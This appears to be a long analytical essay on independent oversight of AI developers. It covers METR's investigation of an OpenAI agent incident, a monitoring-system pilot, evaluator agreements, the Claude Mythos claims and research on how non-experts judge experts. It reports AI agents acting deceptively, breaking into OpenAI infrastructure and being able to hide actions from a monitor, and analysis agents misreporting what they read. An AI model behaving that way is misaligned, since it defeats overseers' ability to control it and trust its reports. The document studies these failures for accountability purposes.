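OpenAI also supplied the tools for reading the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them all. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly deceptive.

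METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Using a competitor's model might have made the analysis more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system process its confidential records. With more time, investigators could at least check more of the summaries against the transcripts themselves.

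### What the investigators could not say or study

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cuts the report describes. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked where it had done so. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but outsiders can't check the paraphrases.

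METR discloses in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. A redaction notice would not reveal this influence. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors are so frank, and the admission makes METR more believable on other points, but it also shows that an evaluator who takes no fee can still have a reason to be lenient. Researchers in Gujarat could measure how lenient auditors were by taking their own readings, but nobody has done the equivalent for METR's report.

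The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned changes would be enough, and a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the later episode probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* story carried by The Indian Express, quotes his view that the investigation covered "only a small part" of events. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months in less depth. METR did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so for most of the period the public has only the company's account.

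OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations. METR also praised the precedent. The report gives the public much more information than OpenAI's own account did on the narrow questions the two had agreed to cover. It provides much less information about whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem, which someone worried about the next incident would most want to know.

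### A pilot that the public barely saw

METR and Redwood also ran a separate pilot at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

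The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review covered the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

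OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had done so in some previous evaluations. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary leaves out anything important. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

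The three-week pilot probably made OpenAI safer, because two outsiders found problems its own staff had missed and the company had a reason to fix them. It gave everyone else much less evidence. Defenders and critics of partial access can both be right about the pilot, because defenders often have in mind the benefit to the company and critics the benefit to the public.

In an earlier exercise, METR gave the public more information, though it did not claim to show everything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved which of its non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote a public report about all of them. The exercise covered whole companies and did not depend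 on a product launch, which makes it harder for a company to allow scrutiny only when it has a good model to show. Companies still had to agree to take part.

### Promises of employee-level access

In September, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Employee-level access would be a large change from the summer, when investigators had to ask OpenAI for each set of data.

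More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what such a promise should mean in an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
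- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and have direct contact with the company's board.
- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering work, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who assess similar risks, with exceptions for customers' data.

Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan signed. So did people who run or work for organisations that might do the evaluating, including Transluce and METR. They stand to gain from more evaluation work, though the rules on conflicts of interest would also apply to them.

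The letter also cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for the conditions under which an evaluator works, and lists METR, Transluce and the biology testers SecureBio as early adopters. If evaluators describe their access, funding and publication rights in a common form, a journalist who has never negotiated such an agreement can compare two of them. A weak agreement may then be easier to recognize, even when both sides call it independent. But a standard that only requires disclosure can't make a company grant access. The letter calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to become enforceable.

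GovAI's paper goes further, recommending continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. They should cover how the company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models follow their developers' intentions. Continuous access would have helped in July, because investigators already on site could have begun while the evidence was fresh.

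Anthropic has since worked with METR, which lists an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September as a partnership. METR followed this with an in-depth investigation at the company that autumn, though parts of it were redacted. The forum's letter also cites supportive posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but such posts commit a company to very little until someone has agreed on what evaluators may see and publish.

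### The agreements of November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will test the four claims about subversion described earlier. OpenAI has worked with outside testers on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and Apollo is one of its regular partners. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several joint studies with OpenAI on scheming. This experience should help Apollo learn quickly how OpenAI works, but an evaluator that has written research with a company's staff may also find it harder to embarrass them.

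METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can sample saved versions of the model and records from training, and set its own priorities within limits agreed with OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitoring system.

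Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

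The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an outside check.

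The table sets the forum's conditions beside the terms at OpenAI.

| | What the letter asks for | August investigation | Monitoring pilot | November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same systems, data and tools as senior staff doing similar work | Records on request, during six days on site | Internal code and documents, under escort | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on Transluce's further requests |
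| Staff interviews | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Nine researchers | Some technical staff | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Redaction | Time-limited, to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Any non-public information, with a statement on important cuts | Sensitive information, with no independent disclosure of cuts | Confidential information, but Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect on their conclusions |
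| Funding | No reward that depends on findings, and secure funding after a harsh report | No fee, about $400,000 in free model use | No fee for METR, under its standing policy | No fee for Transluce, but OpenAI pays for its computing |
| Publication | Findings and evidence under the evaluator's editorial control | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports from Apollo, and one from Transluce without results on internal-only models |

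The November terms are better than the summer's in some ways. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full report without redactions, so it can read the original if the managers it oversees play down a finding.

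The terms differ most from the letter on access and on talking to staff. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but the Enron case shows why readers should want to know if a company ever rejects someone, and for what reason.

The agreements are also short-term. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce would naturally like the second agreement to be broader. OpenAI could punish a harsh report by offering less access next time, and protection from lawsuits would not prevent that.

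### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several researchers argued that OpenAI had quietly dropped Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal staff messages on Slack. Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, she explained that employees "help you find your blind spots".

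Apollo can propose people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI first, weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers in disputed circumstances. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". He said embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got that access and were not just hired to do a specific job.

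Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigation covers. It also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor. Different terms make sense when the tasks differ, but they make it harder to see whether a company gives more access to evaluators it expects to be more favourable.

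OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company said assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. It argued that the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro. OpenAI also linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord.

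Reuters reported that companies also fear evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. That concern is reasonable when the same few organisations work with several developers. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, is not persuaded that secrecy justifies such tight limits. She pointed out that safety assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

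The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered employee-level access, as Transluce itself says. How much this weakens the results depends on the question being evaluated. To judge whether OpenAI's tests can detect deception, Transluce mainly needs the tests, the models and a large number of transcripts, and it will have some of each. Apollo has a harder task with the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. Apollo could miss an incident outside those limits, or one known only to an engineer whom OpenAI did not select. A favourable opinion on that claim would therefore deserve less trust than one on the tests.

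Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he does not think they fulfill Altman's pledge. This seems the fairest reading of the terms. OpenAI should get credit for the access it has given, and readers should judge each report by that access rather than by what Altman promised in September.

### How to find out who is right

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest developers at 2025 spending levels. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

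Such a fund would copy the central payment in Gujarat. It would particularly help evaluators who now depend on contracts from the companies they examine. It would help METR less, since METR already refuses fees but still worries about being invited back. A fund can choose an evaluator, but the company can still keep the evaluator out or limit what the evaluator sees, unless it has agreed in advance to accept the fund's choice.

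Assigning evaluators to companies would test the problem more directly. A law could let a regulator pick them, or companies could jointly promise to admit any qualified organisation that an independent body sends. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial with hundreds of companies, but two teams could examine the same claim at the same company. One team would negotiate its own terms, while an outside body would choose the other team, which would have wider access. If both reached similar conclusions on several such claims, critics would have less reason to dismiss negotiated work. If the assigned team kept finding serious problems that the negotiating team had missed or softened, the public should trust reports like those of 2026 much less.

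A harsh public finding would also be informative, especially if the company had disputed it. METR's August report was unflattering, and OpenAI still signed another agreement with METR in November, which supports the optimists. But this was a mild test, because OpenAI had already announced the attack when METR arrived, and by the time the public heard about the weaknesses in its monitoring system, the company said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards. A harder test would come if an evaluator found a false claim in a system card, published the finding over the company's objections, and then asked for access again.

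Transluce's list of refused requests will be useful evidence well before that. If OpenAI grants most requests and the 2027 follow-up is as broad as both sides now intend, partial access will have led to more access. If OpenAI refuses the most important requests, or offers narrower terms after a critical report, readers will know that the evaluators' independence had a limit and roughly where it was.

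## Can non-experts tell whom to believe?

Suppose Transluce reports next year that OpenAI's tests for deception are weak, and OpenAI publishes a rebuttal. Most people who hear about the dispute will be unable to follow either argument, so they will have to decide which side to believe. If they can do this sensibly, bad claims will lose support once critics expose them, and public argument about AI risk will be useful far beyond the specialists. Otherwise, fame and confidence will mostly decide whom people believe, and they will trust an executive who has no doubts over an evaluator who admits to some.

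### Goldman's five sources

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject alone. Hardwig had described a lay person's reliance on experts as blind, and Goldman thought this went too far. A novice who doesn't share an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that they are better than the other expert's. He listed five sources of evidence:

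- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- what people who know the field think of the two experts, including their qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record.

A novice can't check most of what experts say about their own field. But when two experts disagree, a novice can notice that one has an answer to every objection and the other never does. Goldman counted having these answers as a sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

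He was especially wary of counting experts. Suppose an expert is 80% likely to believe a claim if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. Her belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who began at even odds should move to 80%. A second expert, equally reliable, who reached the same view through separate work multiplies the odds by four again and takes the novice to 94%. In general, if X(H) means that expert X believes hypothesis H, the two experts together multiply the novice's odds by

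[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)]

The second bracket is what expert Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree whether H is true or false, so the bracket equals 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. A thousand followers of one guru would also add nothing, and neither would someone who adopts X's view only 40% of the time, regardless of whether it is true. For a second opinion to count, Y has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

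When discussing experts' interests, Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But it is much harder for a novice to detect a bias shared by a whole field than to see who sponsored a study.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice can use. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. A novice can therefore learn that someone keeps getting such questions right without learning how they do it. But novices seldom have the track record when they need it. Jurors, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look one up.

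The 2024 paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether assessing the experts reliably moves people from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself ended with mixed feelings. He had shown that a novice can sometimes choose well, but not how often novices have the evidence to do so.

### Anderson's test with a search engine

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that, on at least one major question, lay people could easily find online the evidence they needed to judge which experts to trust. Her criteria, meant for anyone with a high-school education and web access, are whether a speaker has relevant expertise, is honest, and answers to other experts. She argued that lay people should accept what trustworthy experts agree on and suspend judgement where they disagree.

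Anderson's third criterion is the most original. People fail it if they refuse to share data without good reason, take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts, or keep repeating a claim that somebody has publicly refuted. She imagines someone who says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the first speaker hasn't responded to the evidence.

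Anderson tried her criteria on climate change, using only the first few results of a web search and their prominent links. Wikipedia gave her enough information to apply the criteria. It reported a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also covered a petition against the theory with 31,072 signatures. *Scientific American* had sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them.

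But many Americans had not reached the conclusion that Anderson found easy to reach. The share who believed that most scientists thought the planet was warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blamed misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their findings suit one's values. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, participants read about authors with strong academic credentials who said that global warming posed a high risk. Of the participants with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% called these authors trustworthy experts, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

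Another philosopher, Michael Fuerstein, objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turned up confusing jargon and no clear consensus. Anderson replied that economists agreed tax cuts at current American rates don't pay for themselves, but that knowledgeable citizens had failed to make this easy to find. Her argument therefore works only where somebody makes the relevant facts easy for the public to find, as the IPCC and national academies do for climate science.

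AI risk is a harder case than climate change or tax. Experts disagree widely about the largest dangers, and a legislator who has to vote on a bill can't suspend judgement for long. Developers also withhold data more often than climate scientists do, sometimes with good reason. A lay person applying Anderson's third criterion can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse.

### Sheep, beef and the deficit model

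Many scientists once thought that public distrust arose because people knew too little science, and that the remedy was to teach them more. In 1985 a Royal Society report urged British scientists to do so as part of their professional duty. Critics came to call this view the deficit model, because it attributes the whole problem to what the public lacks.

The sociologist Brian Wynne found a different explanation among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto their hills. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last three weeks. Scientists expected the soil to trap the caesium, as the clay soils they knew did. But the acid, peaty soil of the hills let it pass into the grass, so the sheep kept eating it. The government did not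 lift the last restrictions until 2012.

The farmers also knew things the scientists had not asked about. In one experiment, scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, so the results would be useless, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire had spread radioactivity in 1957.

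The farmers Wynne studied could not have measured caesium in soil, but they had watched experts make confident predictions, get them wrong and seldom admit it. They were judging the experts by their track record, Goldman's fifth source of evidence, and more lessons in radiation physics would not have changed that record.

The crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, did even more damage to the deficit model. In 1989 an expert committee told the British government that the risk to people was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human brain disease,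 which has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the British government had not lied about the danger of mad cow disease (BSE) to people. Officials had believed the risk was remote, but they played down the uncertainty because they were anxious to prevent panic, and the public felt betrayed when the reassurance proved wrong. In the same year, a House of Lords committee described a crisis of trust in science and called for dialogue with the public instead of one-way instruction.

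### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The officials who handled BSE assumed that people would panic or stop listening if they heard how much was unknown. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested part of this assumption in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total.

In the first experiment, people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the single figure and the range was not statistically significant.

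The table gives the pooled effects from all four experiments, each relative to stating no uncertainty. Effects are in standard deviations, so −0.15 means that average trust fell by 15% of the typical spread between people's answers.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain people thought the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

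People noticed when a figure came with a numerical range, but they didn't trust whoever supplied it much less, whereas a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust more. In the fourth experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted a migration figure less to begin with but reacted to its uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

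*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Showing a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Readers who learn that a number is uncertain should rely on it somewhat less anyway.

These results are a reason for METR to keep printing its intervals and for developers to say more than that results "may vary". But unemployment and migration figures come from established statistical offices, and the ranges were fairly narrow. Nobody in these experiments saw an interval as wide as METR's for Sol, or heard experts disagree as much as they do about an AI catastrophe. People might well react differently when the uncertainty is so large that it leaves them unsure what to do.

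### Warnings from companies that sell the product

When a company warns that its new model is dangerously capable, it also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. This makes the warning harder to interpret than an admission of fault. Some people take such warnings as candour, and others as advertising.

Goldman's reasoning about followers also applies to a company's warning. If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence of danger. It is evidence if the company would be less likely to issue it about a harmless model, for instance because acting on it means losing sales or because outsiders will soon be able to check it.

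OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known case. In February the company announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Several researchers accused it of seeking headlines and shutting out academics who wanted to study the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had built and published a copy.

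GPT-2 now looks weak, and sceptics often cite OpenAI's warning about it as a false alarm. The lack of misuse counts only somewhat against the warning, because OpenAI presented it as a precaution under uncertainty and gave no probability that could be checked against the outcome. Delaying the release could also have given others time to prepare. Several people involved in that decision, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to found Anthropic, which faced a similar choice seven years after OpenAI did.

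### Judging the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software would get the model first to repair their systems, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

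The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that a test had been run without sandboxing, the barriers that confine a program to one part of a computer, which made the model's job easier than it would be in real life. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played" to some degree, but he still thought the demonstration proved that regulation and technical defences needed work.

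A reader who knows nothing about hacking could start with the arguments. Anthropic described three flaws in detail, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and another in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Marcus's point about sandboxing concerns how soon an attacker could do serious damage. It doesn't affect flaws that Mythos found in real software.

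How large an improvement Claude Mythos seems to be depends partly on how its results are described. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark and Anthropic's previous best model 66.6%, and called this solid incremental progress. The same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, which sounds like a larger improvement. A hospital can't learn from either description how much more likely an attack has become.

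Goldman advised care in weighing agreement among experts. Newport, a computer scientist, recommended Marcus's article and drew on its collection of reactions, so their agreement should count for less than that of two sceptics who reached their views separately. Among those who thought Mythos was a major advance, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated in May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that it was a "step-change", but they were writing for Anthropic. Anthropic's launch partners were using the model on credits from the company, and some of them, such as Amazon and Google, have invested in it. A source told Axios that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for limited release. A rival's separate experience with its own model is better evidence than a partner's praise, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest in being thought powerful.

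The best second opinion came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on tests the institute had been developing since 2023, from simple questions to simulated attacks with many steps. The institute called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. It could have found that the model was no better than its predecessors, so its agreement counts as evidence. Its wording also gives Marcus some support, because a step up in a fast-rising trend is less dramatic than a break from it.

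Anthropic has the advantage in qualifications, because Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the May follow-up, is a well-known computer security specialist and neither Marcus nor Newport is. The critics seem to have less of a stake in the answer, though Marcus has built a reputation on doubting AI companies' claims and would find it awkward to confirm one. AISLE, a security company that reproduced some of Mythos's findings with smaller open models, also stood to gain if the largest models were not far ahead.

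The **record** was thin in April but has become easier to check. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the three flaws that Anthropic described, and a novice can see that a repair exists without understanding it. Anthropic promised to reveal other flaws once they were fixed and to report publicly within 90 days, which gave outsiders dates and specific claims to hold it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos lists corrections made the day after publication, including the removal of a quotation that was credited to Mythos but came from an older model. The mistake was careless, but correcting it in public counts in Anthropic's favour under Anderson's third criterion.

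A careful novice could conclude from all this that Mythos was really better at finding and exploiting flaws than earlier models, and that the immediate danger to the public was much less certain. Reaching this sensible conclusion required no knowledge of hacking, but it did depend on a government institute that ran its own tests and software projects that publish their repairs. Without them, the novice would have had to choose between a company with an obvious interest and critics who could not examine the model.

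The evidence does not show whether the warning was candid or marketing, because a company that sincerely feared misuse and one that had found a profitable way to sell a frightening product might both have acted as Anthropic did. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding its best model from general sale for a time, but it also set a price for participants who used up their credits. In October it opened its most capable models to approved security professionals in three tiers of access.

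### What moves opinion

Few people will go through five kinds of evidence about a model they can't use. Surveys suggest that most start out distrusting the institutions involved. When the Pew Research Center polled Americans in 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Caution about an interested party is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone decide which company's claim is true, or whether a government institute's test deserves more trust than a company's launch post.

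In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would get them to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers also drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Yet in several polls around 60% of people said they were worried about losing control of AI, so people can evidently hold that worry without giving it much priority.

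Trippenbach and colleagues observe that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings from famous scientists, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. They recommend telling such stories because vivid examples make a risk seem more likely, regardless of how common it is. They say they want to mobilise the public, and their advice may be good for that purpose. But a campaign that plays down AI's risks could use the same technique, which should worry anyone who hopes that public argument favours the better-supported claim.

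The study measured which messages move people, not whether they can tell a good expert from a bad one. A message test can't show whether someone ignored a message about extinction because it was frightening, because it was remote from daily life, or because they had considered the experts' disagreement and decided to wait.

### Testing lay judgement

Researchers could use past disputes to test whether non-experts can tell which expert to believe. They would collect disagreements between experts about AI that have since been settled, such as whether a model would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 or whether a benchmark's questions were sound. Participants who did not know the outcome would read a statement from each side and choose which expert to believe. Some would see only the statements, while others would also see who paid each expert, each expert's track record, and whether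 anyone had tested the claim independently. The researchers would vary the experts' fame and confidence independently of whether they were right.

If people chose the right expert much more often when they saw these facts, Anderson's optimism would be justified, and the practical task would be to make the facts easy to find. If most people still chose based on a famous name or a confident tone, the public would need intermediaries to judge the experts for them. The earlier experiment with two AI advisers supports the optimists, but those advisers had no reputations that could influence people's choices.

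The result would also have to hold outside the laboratory, where people aren't given a summary of each expert's record. To test this, researchers could publish a running list of specific claims by developers, evaluators and critics, score each claim once the outcome is known, and survey the public every few months on whom they trust. If trust rose and fell with the scores, that would show that people were learning from the record. If it followed political loyalty instead, as it did in Kahan's experiment on climate scientists, publishing better records would do little good by itself.

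## Can a claim be checked without publishing secret or dangerous details?

A public list of scored claims works only if somebody can find out which claims were true, but developers say they cannot release much of the evidence. Publishing it might help an attacker or a competitor, or let a model learn the answers to a test. Some critics conclude that the public cannot verify such claims, and that any assurance based on hidden evidence has to be taken on trust. Others think examiners can test the claims while protecting most secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, showing the most sensitive details only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises.

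The two sides partly mean different things by verification. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), defines verification as one party's ability to confirm another's actions or claims. By that definition, an auditor who reads a secret file can verify a claim that nobody else can check. The critics want anyone to be able to repeat the check. Some technical tools let outsiders repeat part of the check without seeing the secret, but that part is often smaller than it sounds.

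### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies and evaluators have four main reasons to keep evidence secret. The right precaution depends on whom they need to keep it from.

| Reason | Who should not see it | Suitable remedy | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Anyone who might use it to cause harm | Vetted examiners see the details and publish the finding | The examiners' skill and honesty |
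| Trade secrets | Competitors | Confidentiality agreements with an end date, or tools that test a model without revealing it | That the company showed the examiner everything relevant |
| Spoiling a test | The developer whose model will take it | Keep the questions private, then publish them when the test retires | That the questions are sound |
| Personal data | Nearly everyone, often including the auditor | Run the count where the data is stored and release only totals | That the count covered the right data |

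Some details also need to stay secret longer than others. Test questions can be published as soon as nobody uses them, and a training method may lose its commercial value within a few years, but a recipe for a weapon may stay dangerous for decades. If a company marks a missing page only as "confidential", readers don't know which reason applies, so they cannot judge whether the company is protecting the public or itself.

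Personal data is often the easiest to protect, because an auditor may need only a total. An auditor could repeat OpenAI's estimate of how often Sol would break its harassment policy on the company's own computers, and take away only one number. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, has described a similar check in which an outside evaluator searched training data by keyword for documents about dangerous biological agents.

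### The bird flu papers

Dangerous details are harder to protect, because other scientists may need them to repeat the work. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

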